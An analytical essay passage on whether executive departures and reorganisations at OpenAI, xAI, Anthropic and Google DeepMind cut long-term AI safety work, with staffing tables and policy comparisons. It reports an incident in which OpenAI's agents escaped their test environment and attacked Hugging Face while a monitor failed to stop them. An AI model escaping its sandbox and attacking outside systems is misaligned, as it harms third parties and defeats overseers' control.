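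Mądry and Candela both stayed at OpenAI after giving up the post. Each would still have been there if a model his team had tested later caused harm, so changing jobs within the company gave him little reason to neglect the testing. Reorganisation better explains both changes, though OpenAI has said little about why it moved Mądry.

Changes in the quality of the work are harder to judge. In April 2025, OpenAI published a second version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangers it tests for and how it decides on safeguards. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, was glad to see an update but accused OpenAI of quietly dropping a promise to test versions of its models given extra training in risky fields such as bioengineering. The Financial Times reported that month that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. The company suggested this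 description was unfair.

Staff had only nine days to test GPT-4o before its release in May 2024, according to Fortune, and Mądry still led Preparedness then. The rush to release came before the changes in leadership, which suggests that competition, rather than the missing head of Preparedness, was the main cause.

Sharing the work among several teams also made it harder to follow, even for staff. A former employee told Obsolete that they could never really tell what OpenAI had promised on safety, whether it had kept those promises, or who was working on them. The new framework described the Safety Advisory Group's role without naming its members.

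Scandinaro's appointment suggested that OpenAI wanted one person in charge again. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* reported that Altman gave the arrival of "extremely powerful models" as a reason for stronger safety measures. The arrangement lasted about six months. By August 2026, OpenAI was again dividing the team's duties among other groups. Brockman defended the change as "deeper integration" of safety with research and model development, according to CTech.

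## OpenAI's leadership changes from mid-2026

At least seven senior people left OpenAI or announced they were leaving in July and August 2026, as the company prepared to go public. Three of them had run products, operations or sales. The other four, including Achiam, had worked on safety, ethics or the company's mission. In the same two months, OpenAI put its safety teams under a research executive and divided the Preparedness team's work among several leaders.

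The executives who reorganised safety stayed, and there is no sign that the departing heads of products, operations and sales had much say over safety research. So although from outside it could look as if departing executives dropped safety work, the evidence doesn't suggest that they did.

### Who left and who took over

OpenAI does not publish its executives' budgets, so the table lists what each person ran.

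| Person | Time in post | What they ran | Stated reason | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidji Simo | August 2025 to July 2026 | Products | Health | Greg Brockman |
| Johannes Heidecke | 2024 to July 2026 | Safety systems | None reported | Saachi Jain, at first as interim head |
| Chloé Bakalar | August 2025 to July 2026 | Ethics, with no team reported | Declined to comment | None |
| Brad Lightcap | 2022 to April 2026 as chief operating officer, then special projects until August | Business operations | To start something new | None reported |
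| Denise Dresser | December 2025 to August 2026 | Sales | To pursue other opportunities | Dali Rajic |

Simo went on medical leave in April, and Brockman, OpenAI's president, ran her product teams while she was away. Zeff, who reported the July changes for Wired, writes that Brockman kept those teams when Simo stepped down and also took charge of how OpenAI sells its products. She stayed on as a part-time adviser.

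Heidecke told staff that he was leaving in the same week. He had joined OpenAI as a safety analyst in 2021 and took over safety systems when Lilian Weng left. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that his work covered alignment, the reward systems used in training, and tests for dangerous capabilities. Axios reported that Sandhini Agarwal, who in 2025 chaired the committee responsible for safety decisions, also left in July.

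Bakalar left that month without an announcement. She had previously been chief ethicist at Meta. At OpenAI, she worked on ethical approaches to developing models, how people interact with AI and whether machines could be conscious. She was the company's only dedicated ethicist, according to a person familiar with her role cited in the Financial Times article *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*.

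Lightcap had been at OpenAI since 2018, first as finance chief. In April 2026 he stepped down as chief operating officer to lead special projects, including a joint venture with private equity firms to sell software to businesses, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI COO Shifts Out of Role, AGI CEO Taking Medical Leave* (2026). On August 11 he announced that he was leaving the company. Dresser, a former chief executive of Slack, announced her departure the same week, and The Verge quoted her note to staff about pursuing "other opportunities". Her successor, Rajic, came from the cybersecurity company Wiz.

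Some of these people may have kept a smaller stake in OpenAI than founders such as Sutskever did. Forlini (2026) reports in *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker* that the company had recently bought back shares from its employees, and that two former employees said many people made around $10 million. Forlini speculates that Lightcap probably sold shares too. A smaller stake would matter in his case only if he had some control over safety research, and nothing in the reports on his career suggests that he did.

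### Safety moves under research

OpenAI had started to move safety under research before Heidecke left. The Information reported that by early April Altman had stopped directly overseeing safety so he could concentrate on raising capital and building data centres, according to *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, a summary on the AI news site Intelligibberish. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, took over safety, and Brockman took over security.

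In July, Chen told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Jain, who had led safety teams before, would run safety systems under Glaese. If Heidecke had reported directly to Chen, his old job was now one level lower, which might have made it less attractive, though he has not been quoted as saying so. Zeff writes that Heidecke's departure followed the reorganisation, but the two became public together, and outsiders can't tell whether he left because of the reorganisation or his plan to leave made it easier.

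Chen's reasons were mostly about speed. He wrote that OpenAI was training models more often and releasing them sooner, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He told Wired that safety should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

The case for this resembles the one for spreading Superalignment's staff among other teams, and it has the same weakness. People close to a launch tend to end up working on it. But Glaese came from alignment research, so she may protect slow projects better than a manager who had only handled launches. Whether she does probably depends on how Chen and the executives above him judge her.

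Critics also worry about the safety team's independence. Stan points out that this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed safety under a research leader. A research chief gets credit for new models, so a safety lead who wants to delay one now has to persuade managers who want to release it. If The Information is right, Heidecke's team was already in that position by April, so the July change was smaller than the headlines implied.

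The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and assigned subjects such as biological and cyber risk to senior staff in other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. According to an update to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), a spokesperson said on August 18 that the company had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain.

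Both accounts describe separate leaders for separate risks, but they differ on whether those leaders still form a team. The Next Web's original article objected that no single group could now see the whole picture and that OpenAI had not named the people who would decide when a model was too dangerous. The spokesperson's reply partly met the second objection by naming Jain, whom OpenAI now called head of safety, without the word "interim". The Next Web also gave an argument for the change, that a central risk team can end up filing warnings that nobody acts on.

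Nobody in Preparedness appears to have lost a job. Scandinaro, the team's leader, moved to studying the implications of AI systems that improve themselves. That work may take longer to pay off than pre-release testing, so this move, at least, was toward longer-term work.

### Robinson's argument about trial and error

David Robinson resigned after three and a half years at OpenAI and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic on October 3. He had led work on transparency in the safety team, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports that he had also helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches.

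OpenAI's usual method, which it calls iterative deployment, is to release a system, look for problems and then improve the safeguards. Robinson argues that this method guarantees occasional failures, since it relies on them to show what needs fixing. The failures also get bigger as models become more capable, so one could eventually be too serious to recover from. He wants labs to run more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster.

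His main example was an incident that OpenAI had confirmed in the summer. During internal testing, its AI agents broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then strengthened its defences, but they failed again. *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a long retelling of the essay by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that the monitoring system raised an alarm but didn't stop the model, and that two and a half hours passed before someone shut down the training run by hand.

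Aviation also became safe partly by trial and error, as investigators studied crashes and manufacturers fixed the causes, so Robinson's case depends on how bad a single failure could get. Investigators can learn from a plane crash because the rest of the world survives it. People can also study and fix what went wrong when an agent breaks into another company's computers, and OpenAI could reasonably say that its method still works at that scale. Robinson doubts that this will last, because he thinks the industry has only coarse ways to measure whether models share human values.

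He also wants labs to develop new science to make sure models behave safely when nobody is watching, and to do so before they build much stronger systems. This is safety work whose benefits come slowly, and he says OpenAI's pace left no time for it. He wrote that he and his colleagues were so busy "sprinting" that they seldom got to consider big changes, much less make them. He concluded that stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside the company.

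OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, added that the company was making its test environments more secure, working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch article. These measures are reasonable responses to the Hugging Face attack, but they don't really answer the complaint about culture, since each one improves a safeguard after a failure, the method Robinson was criticising.

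His exit is close to a protest resignation, because he left over the company's priorities. But he did not describe a particular cut or a fight he lost, and he admitted that perhaps he should have stayed and pushed for change. He had hired a public relations firm, though he said the decision to speak out was his alone.

A few days earlier, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, whom it accused of mishandling sensitive information. 新智元 treats the dismissals and Robinson's resignation as parts of one upheaval but gives no evidence of a link, and Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch reported none. The dismissals were neither resignations nor budget cuts. They leave three fewer people working on safety unless OpenAI replaces them, and they might make others less willing to raise concerns. Neither effect would be a reason to count the dismissals with the executives' exits.

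### What happened to safety resources

If departing executives had cut safety work, its staff, computing power or funding should have fallen before they left. The news reports on the exits and the merger contain scattered evidence about particular jobs and costs, but give no totals for safety staff, computing power or funding before or after July. They also do not mention any change in OpenAI's grants to outside researchers.

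The evidence on staff is mixed. OpenAI lost several experienced safety leaders and did not replace Bakalar, but it filled Heidecke's post from within and kept the Preparedness staff. On September 10, less than a month before his resignation became public, Robinson was still advertising for an editor to work on safety transparency. Someone making a horizon cut would be unlikely to recruit for the team before leaving.

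OpenAI said that it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review 50 petabytes of records for signs that its agents had done things they shouldn't have, as Bot Mutiny also reported. At that rate, a full year of review would cost more than $180 million, a little under half a percent of OpenAI's annualised revenue, which The Next Web put above $40 billion in August. This is a large sum for safety, but it pays for responding to an incident, and a company could spend it while eliminating its long-range research.

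Compute matters more for that research, but figures are lacking. OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its July 2023 compute ran for four years, so its last year began in July 2026, just as Chen was merging the teams. If the pledge meant that most of the compute was due at the end, safety research should have received seven to seventeen times as much that year as in any earlier one. None of the coverage of the merger mentions such an increase. OpenAI reads the pledge as company-wide, so it could also count monitoring and incident reviews towards the total.

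OpenAI widened its monitoring of training runs that autumn, as it described in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026). But published work is a poor guide to the effects of the summer's changes, because researchers often start a project many months before they publish it. If the merger pulled people away from slow research in July, the gap in OpenAI's papers might not appear until well into 2027.

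Paul Christiano, a well-known critic of fast AI development, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation on September 9. He once led alignment research at OpenAI and helped invent the method of training models on human feedback. He also joined the board's Safety and Security Committee, which has the final say over safety decisions, according to 新智元. On joining, Christiano warned that rapid progress in AI carried a real risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near future, a warning Robinson quoted in his essay.

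A committee that can refuse to approve a release is a serious check on an executive who wants to rush one. It is much less useful for protecting slow research, because experiments that a team lacks the compute to run never reach the committee for approval. Christiano could press for that research, and his background suggests that he would want to, but the reports do not mention any committee power to set budgets. His appointment also came after the merger and the main exits, so it cannot have affected them.

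### Horizon cut, common cause or no cut

The horizon explanation fits these exits badly. Simo had handed her teams to Brockman three months before she stepped down, and Lightcap and Dresser worked on the business side. Heidecke did run safety teams, but much of their work produced results by the next release, and his reputation depended on those results. Chen, who decided on the July merger, stayed. Heidecke may have known for months that he would leave and neglected longer projects, but there is no evidence of it.

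A common cause is much more plausible. By mid-August, twelve executives had left OpenAI in 2026, by a Business Insider count that The Next Web cites, and several of them had nothing to do with safety. Altman had told staff to drop "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT, and OpenAI closed its video app, Sora. Axios reported that Brockman was rebuilding the leadership to overtake Anthropic in sales to businesses before the listing, and one of its sources described the exits as an overdue clearing-out of underperformers. (The source was anonymous, and that description flatters whoever decided on the changes.)

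A stock market listing could also make people who stay think more short-term. Investors are about to judge the company, much as a board judges a chief executive whose contract is up for renewal, and staff will soon be able to sell their shares more easily. In the year of the listing, even an OpenAI executive who plans to stay for ten years might therefore prefer to put compute into something customers will pay for rather than long-term safety work. Chief executives in Edmans, Fang and Lewellen's study similarly held back investment when their shares vested.

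The listing is unlikely to be the whole explanation. OpenAI broke up Superalignment and AGI Readiness in 2024, long before a listing was close. In the memo, Chen blamed faster training and shorter release cycles, which come from competition between labs and would exist without the listing. The listing probably sped up changes that OpenAI would have made anyway. Simo's departure followed a medical leave and should not count as evidence for any of these explanations.

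It's also possible that OpenAI didn't cut long-term safety work. It kept the Preparedness staff, expanded monitoring and paid for an expensive review. On August 7, it said it would slow the development of Astra, its next model, to strengthen its security. The Next Web reported that Astra's hacking abilities had reached a level that OpenAI called critical. A company that had stopped caring about safety would probably not have slowed its next model while preparing to go public.

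The slowdown was short. OpenAI began training a significantly more powerful model on August 28 and had released Astra by September 8, according to Fortune (2026). It may have fixed the security problems by then, so the short delay does not prove carelessness. The delay, the monitoring and the review all dealt with dangers from current models. They suggest that OpenAI's total safety spending held steady or rose in 2026, but they do not show whether it spent less on safety research for later models.

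The clearest reduction came when Bakalar left and OpenAI stopped employing a dedicated ethicist. Some of her subjects, such as machine consciousness, are about as remote from the next release as anything the company studies. Of the changes in these months, this comes closest to a cut made by a departed executive's successor, although OpenAI says that many research teams now share the work. Bakalar had argued for something similar, telling a conference that an AI developer should never have just one person as its moral centre.

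## xAI after the departure of its founders

Elon Musk started xAI in 2023 with 11 co-founders, and by the end of March 2026 all 11 had left. One of them, Jimmy Ba, led both research and safety, so he is more likely than anyone who left OpenAI to have cut long-term safety work as his departure approached. But xAI's safety work seems to have been thin long before Ba left, and Musk, who had the final say over it, stayed.

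### Who left and when

| Founder | Left | Role or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Kyle Kosic | Mid-2024 | Ran infrastructure, went to OpenAI |
| Christian Szegedy | February 2025 | Researcher, formerly at Google |
| Igor Babuschkin | August 2025 | Chief engineer, started a venture capital firm |
| Greg Yang | January 2026 | Health |
| Tony Wu | About February 10, 2026 | Led the reasoning team |
| Jimmy Ba | About February 10, 2026 | Led research and safety |
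| Toby Pohlen | February 26, 2026 | No reason reported |
| Zihang Dai and Guodong Zhang | Mid-March 2026 | No reason reported |
| Manuel Kroiss | March 2026 | Led pretraining |
| Ross Nordeen | March 27, 2026 | Musk's "right-hand operator" |

Nolan's *X-odus* (2026) reported that half of xAI's twelve founders, a count that includes Musk, had left by February 11. AI Directory gives the departure dates for Pohlen, Dai and Zhang, and The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026) covers the last two departures. Only Musk remained after that, so the number of departed founders was still 11 in December 2026.

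It is unclear how many of the founders chose to leave. According to CNN, Musk posted on February 11 that xAI had reorganised to grow faster, which "unfortunately required parting ways with some people". The Next Web reports that Ba resigned amid tensions over demands to improve the models' performance. In his own announcement, Ba thanked Musk and promised to stay close to the team. If Musk pushed Ba out at short notice, Ba may never have expected to leave, in which case he couldn't have cut long-term work in anticipation of leaving.

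### The merger with SpaceX

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI on February 2, 2026, and paid in shares. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion. xAI had merged with the social network X in March 2025, so the deal put all three businesses under one owner. Musk said the purpose was to build data centres in orbit. Sceptics pointed out that it also gave xAI a way to pay for chips and electricity.

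Seven of the 11 founders left within eight weeks of the merger. The merger is an obvious possible cause of both their departures and any cuts to safety work, because it came with a reorganisation that could have affected safety. Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) reports that Musk divided the company into four areas, none of them for safety: the Grok chatbot, coding, video, and Macrohard, a project to build a software company run by AI agents. He told staff, "If you are moving faster, you will be the leader." The deal also gave xAI's shareholders stock in a company that planned to list within months, which may have made it easier for founders to leave without giving up much money.

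However, the merger can't explain the four earlier exits or any underspending on safety in 2024 and 2025. It may itself have resulted from xAI's weak position. In March, Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around", as Fortune (2026) reported, and he admitted that its coding tools could not compete with Anthropic's and OpenAI's. He was still worried in August, after SpaceX had bought the coding company Cursor for $60 billion. *Not 'Used to Losing'* (Pearl, 2026) describes a meeting, first reported by The Information, at which Musk told Cursor's staff that xAI had "fallen behind".

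A lab that is behind has reasons to look for a rich partner, replace its leaders and skip work that doesn't improve the next model. Murphy and Zimmerman explained R&D cuts at struggling companies in much the same way. This explanation covers more of the period at xAI than the merger does, because xAI was already trying to catch up in early 2024.

Being behind may have made xAI's leaders impatient with safety, but the company could still afford it. Safety staff are cheap compared with chips. Thirty more researchers at $1 million each would have cost $30 million a year, and Tesla alone invested $2 billion in xAI in January 2026. OpenAI was also under heavy competitive pressure and kept dozens of people on safety work.

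### Safety work before the exits

For most of 2025, xAI's safety team had two or three members, according to two people cited in The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*. The team's job was to prevent major harms, such as someone using Grok to build a cyberweapon. Similar teams at OpenAI and other rivals had dozens of members.

The most detailed account comes from Devin Kim, an engineer who joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about 30 employees. He sued xAI and SpaceX in June 2026, claiming that Ba had fired him for raising safety concerns. *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, 2026) alleges that Kim told Ba in December 2024 that safety had too few resources. Only one of the 11 founders, Kosic, had left by then, so if Kim is right, the shortage came before nearly all of the exits.

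These are one side's allegations, and Kim is seeking damages. xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). But the Post's figure for the size of the team and xAI's public record both support the general picture.

In July 2025, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a safety report. Fortune (2025) quoted Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who called this "reckless" and wondered what tests xAI had run. Marks works for a competitor, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that summer that all the major companies lacked robust strategies. Still, the other leading labs normally published such reports. The day before the release, Grok had praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed bad code.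 Kim says the company had given the model clumsy instructions to counter what Musk saw as "woke" bias and should have fixed the training instead. Kim also says Ba had resisted adding guardrails to Grok 4.

Months later, Grok produced sexualised images of real people, including children, and X's users spread them widely. The Post reports that safety teams at X had repeatedly warned managers that the company's AI tools could produce such images. Ba is not reported to have run those teams. If managers in a different part of Musk's business were also ignoring warnings, the cause was probably leadership above Ba.

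### Ba, Musk and the safety budget

Ba had power over safety staff. Kim reported to him from December 2024 and says Ba called AI safety "useless" and rejected the measures Kim and others proposed. Kim moved to the safety team full-time in July 2025. Ba fired him on September 15, the week Kim was due to present his findings on Grok's racial and political bias. Dan Hendrycks, xAI's outside safety adviser, objected during the meeting and again that night, without success. Kim says most of the safety team then left.

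It is less clear that Ba controlled the budget. Neither Kim's complaint nor the news reports identify who decided how many safety staff to hire or how much compute they got. Musk could overrule Ba. Kim alleges that in August 2025 Ba misdescribed a coding model to avoid tests required by European rules, and that Musk had to step in. Three days before Kim was fired, he briefed Musk in person on the safety project, and Musk complained that Ba could not name a single rubric xAI used to evaluate its models. On the night of his firing, Kim wrote to Musk asking to be reinstated and got no answer. So by Kim's account, Musk knew about the work and had doubts about Ba, but let the dismissal stand.

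xAI's safety team, already tiny, lost most of its members some time after September 2025, and Ba, the executive in charge of it, left in February. The timing looks a bit like a horizon cut, but there is no evidence that Ba already expected to leave in September, and his hostility to safety work went back much further. Kim says that in about the fall of 2024, Ba remarked that "AI will kill us all anyway" and that he simply wanted to build superintelligence as fast as possible. Someone who believes that will see almost no benefit in safety research, however long he plans to stay.

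Most of the work that Ba stopped was also short-term. Kim was measuring bias in a model already in use and collecting data on whether Grok could help someone make a biological weapon. Both projects could have improved the next release. A departing executive who wanted a good final year had little reason to cancel them, except that they might delay a launch or embarrass him. If Kim's story is accurate, Ba's dislike of the work and the pressure to ship are enough to explain the dismissal. The staff who followed Kim out may have resigned in protest, though their reasons are not reported.

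Musk's part is harder to judge, because former employees disagree about him. Kim says Musk expected xAI to obey the law and test its models properly, and that Ba ignored him. Other former staff blamed Musk when they spoke to The Verge in February 2026. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* summarises their claim that he pushed for a less restricted model because he saw safety measures as censorship. Futurism's *Safety Last* quotes one of them as saying "There is zero safety whatsoever in the company". They had left only recently, so they were probably describing xAI under Ba as much as after him.

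Both accounts could be partly true. Musk may want tests for bioweapons and also dislike limits on what a chatbot can say. Kim's case is also stronger if he can show that he was carrying out the owner's wishes when his manager fired him, so the complaint may portray Musk more favorably than a neutral history would.

Musk responded to the criticism by saying that safety is everyone's job, according to the headline of MEXC's *Everyone's job is safety* (2026). OpenAI defended the breakup of its own safety teams in much the same way. The argument is weaker at xAI because OpenAI had dozens of specialists to spread across the company, while xAI had two or three.

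A short time horizon is a poor explanation for Musk's views, whatever they are. He owns much of the company and showed no sign of leaving, and the studies of founder-led firms suggest, if anything, that founders who stay plan further ahead. He may give little weight to benefits for people outside the company, or he may care about the public but think this particular work doesn't help them.

### The risk framework before and after

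xAI has published rules for managing serious risks, and comparing the versions is one way to look for a change after Ba left. In August 2025, xAI (2025) set two numerical limits for releasing a model. It had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. The second limit is very loose, since a model could lie in 49% of cases and pass. xAI said it planned to add more limits.

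The December version (xAI, 2025) kept the same two and added no others. By June 2026, four months after Ba's exit, xAI had removed both (xAI, 2026).

| | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted questions answered | Under 1 in 20 | Under 1 in 20 | No number |
| Dishonesty on MASK | Under 1 in 2 | Under 1 in 2 | No number |
| Tests identified by name | Yes | Yes | No |
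| Tests required before public release | Results "may" affect safeguards | Reviews include test results | Yes, as a precondition |

In the June version, xAI also dropped the list of specific steps towards a biological weapon that Grok should refuse to explain, and the credit to outside groups such as SecureBio and RAND for helping to identify them. Without the numbers, outsiders can't tell whether a model has failed. This is the clearest weakening of xAI's written safety rules after the founders left.

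But other parts became stricter. xAI promised a full risk assessment at least once a year and added large-scale manipulation to the dangers it considers. In December it had relied on the model's basic refusals to prevent cyberattacks, arguing that Grok was a worse hacker than a human professional. In June it accepted that frontier models could give attackers real help, and described dedicated tests, filters and monitoring. The document mentions risk tiers and thresholds without specifying them, so xAI may still use numbers internally.

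Regulation probably explains more of these revisions than any departure. The December version uses a definition of catastrophic risk from a California law that took effect days later, and the June version takes its categories from the European Union's code of practice for AI. xAI was also due to give the government early access to its models, according to a May 2026 headline in Claims Journal.

A company can rewrite a policy at almost no cost, so these three documents are weak evidence about spending. They also deal mainly with work that produces results by the next release. In all three, xAI says in nearly identical words that it is working towards more realistic test environments. In the June version, xAI says that work on loss of control centres on scalable oversight, which would count as long-term safety work, but it gives no staff numbers, budget or research plan.

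### Why a tiny team can hide a cut

Suppose one lab has three safety researchers and another has 30. Each researcher has a one in ten chance of leaving for personal reasons in any six-month period, and the labs don't hire replacements immediately. An outsider sees that a team has shrunk by at least a third and wants to know whether an executive cut it.

A single resignation is enough to cause a fall of this size at the small lab. If each person has a 10% chance of leaving in a six-month period, the chance that at least one of three leaves is 27%, so such a fall will happen about once every two years even if the lab cuts nothing. At the large lab, at least ten people would have to leave in the same six months, and the chance of that is about 1 in 2,000. People often leave in groups, so the real chance is higher, but the gap between the labs would still be large. The same percentage fall is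 therefore good evidence that something happened at the large lab but almost no evidence that anything happened at the small one.

An executive also has little to gain from cutting a small team, as was true of research at the companies in the R&D studies that spent almost nothing on it. If Ba had wanted to free up people and compute before leaving, closing the entire safety team would have given him two or three engineers at a company with one of the largest computing clusters in the world.

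An increase in safety staff would be much easier to detect than a cut. If a departing executive had under-resourced safety work and a successor who planned further ahead restored it, xAI's team might have grown from three people to 15 or 20 after February 2026, and even a rough head count would show the change. The June framework describes more assessments than before, but xAI may have hired new safety staff to carry them out or assigned them to the people who build Grok.

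## Anthropic and Google DeepMind as comparison cases

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have lost far fewer leaders than OpenAI and xAI. If executives neglect long-term safety work because they expect to leave, these labs should neglect it less. The evidence on Anthropic is mixed. In February 2026, with its founders still in charge, the company gave up its main safety promise, and in November it delayed training its next model to work on security and alignment. Google DeepMind has mostly added to its safety rules, but it promised less to begin with.

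### Who has stayed

Anthropic's seven co-founders all left OpenAI in 2020, according to Palazzolo's organisation chart *Anthropic*, which The Information updated in May 2026. All seven appear to have stayed at Anthropic. Dario Amodei is still chief executive, and his sister Daniela sits on the board. Founders have also served as Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's main safety policy and is supposed to make sure it has enough resources. The post passed from Sam McCandlish to Jared Kaplan in 2024. Evan Hubinger, who joined in 2023, was leading alignment science in September 2026, and Jan Leike moved to Anthropic from OpenAI in 2024.

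Anthropic's founders have worked there for a combined total of about 40 years, and none has left. If each had a 7% chance of leaving in any year, the chance of no departures would be only about one in twenty, so the true departure rate is probably lower. This calculation assumes that the founders decide independently, which is doubtful because they left their last employer together. At a 7% departure rate, with the other base-case numbers unchanged, an executive wants a return of $1.19 on a dollar of safety work, compared with $1.86 at 25%. The founders' shares and reputations should bring the figure even closer to $1.

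The horizon problem should therefore be weak at Anthropic, and its safety commitments should be steadier than at OpenAI or xAI.

The rest of the company is much newer. Palazzolo's chart shows Anthropic growing from roughly 300 employees in December 2023 to about 3,000, so at least nine in ten joined after that date. The safety teams would have had to grow tenfold to keep their share of the staff.

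Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014. Suleyman left Google in 2022, but in early 2026 Hassabis was still chief executive and Legg was chief AGI scientist. Other senior scientists have left. Constantin (2026) reported in *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic* that Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, went to Anthropic in June 2026 after nearly nine years, one day after Noam Shazeer left for OpenAI. Neither Jumper nor Shazeer was known for running safety work.

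It is less clear who leads DeepMind's safety teams now, or how big they are. Helen King was still vice president for responsibility in February 2026, when she co-wrote *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026). King, Four Flynn and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment, announced a new version of the lab's safety framework in September 2025. In August 2024, Dragan, Rohin Shah and Seb Farquhar wrote on the Alignment Forum that DeepMind's main team working on existential risk had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024, nearly doubling in under two years. Those figures are now old.

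### Changes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out which dangerous model abilities would require stronger protections, and grouped the protections into AI Safety Levels. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

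The table shows the main changes since the start of 2025, drawn from the version history on Anthropic's website and the change log in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Versions 3.1 and 3.3 mostly revised definitions. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic still listed 3.4 as the current version.

| Version | Loosened or removed | Tightened or added |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | Promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
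| 2.2, May 2025 | Required security against sophisticated insiders | None |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Promise to stop without adequate safeguards, whatever rivals do | Public risk reports and safety goals |
| 3.2, April 2026 | None | Independent trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Unredacted risk reports for all staff with regular clearance (now at least 200 people) | Duty to disclose redactions |

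Anthropic gave a reason for each of the 2025 changes. It said it stopped promising to define tests a level ahead because dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups. It narrowed the security standard because it thought the danger from weapons came mainly from the many users who might get past a model's safeguards, and much less from the few employees able to steal a model. That argument is reasonable, but the change conveniently took effect eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it held to that standard.

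Version 3.0 was a much bigger change. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own because of a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, it argues, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

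Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, in which case Anthropic will match their precautions. Neither covers a close race against a careless rival. Amodei says that American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic may seldom have a clear enough lead for the first situation to arise.

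GovAI thought the change improved transparency but worried that rivals would use it to justify weakening their own policies. Anthropic calls the goals in its new Frontier Safety Roadmap public goals rather than "hard commitments", so missing one would embarrass the company but not oblige it to stop anything. Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The leaders whose long tenure might make a commitment credible can therefore also change it with the board's approval.

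Anthropic also revised the point at which it considers automated AI research dangerous, twice choosing the interpretation that would take longer to reach. The threshold is met when the pace of AI progress doubles, so that one year brings as much progress as two normally would. In Anthropic's example, labs normally scale up compute threefold and make their algorithms three times as efficient each year, a ninefold gain. At double the pace, the gain would be 81-fold. In April 2026 the company clarified that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. In July it added that the threshold would not be met if AI tools were only preventing progress from slowing down.

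If the aim was to avoid the threshold, it did not work for long. The evaluation group METR, which had access to a private version of the company's August risk report, published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). It based this on its overall pace and the models it expected to build, and did not think its newest released model had met the threshold by itself.

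### The November delay

Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. Less than two weeks later, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The delay was mainly meant to protect the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it) and improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). After training each model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable.

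AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model's pre-training from November to January* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report that more than 100 technical staff moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. This group is about 3% of the company's workforce as of May and larger than OpenAI's Superalignment team ever was.

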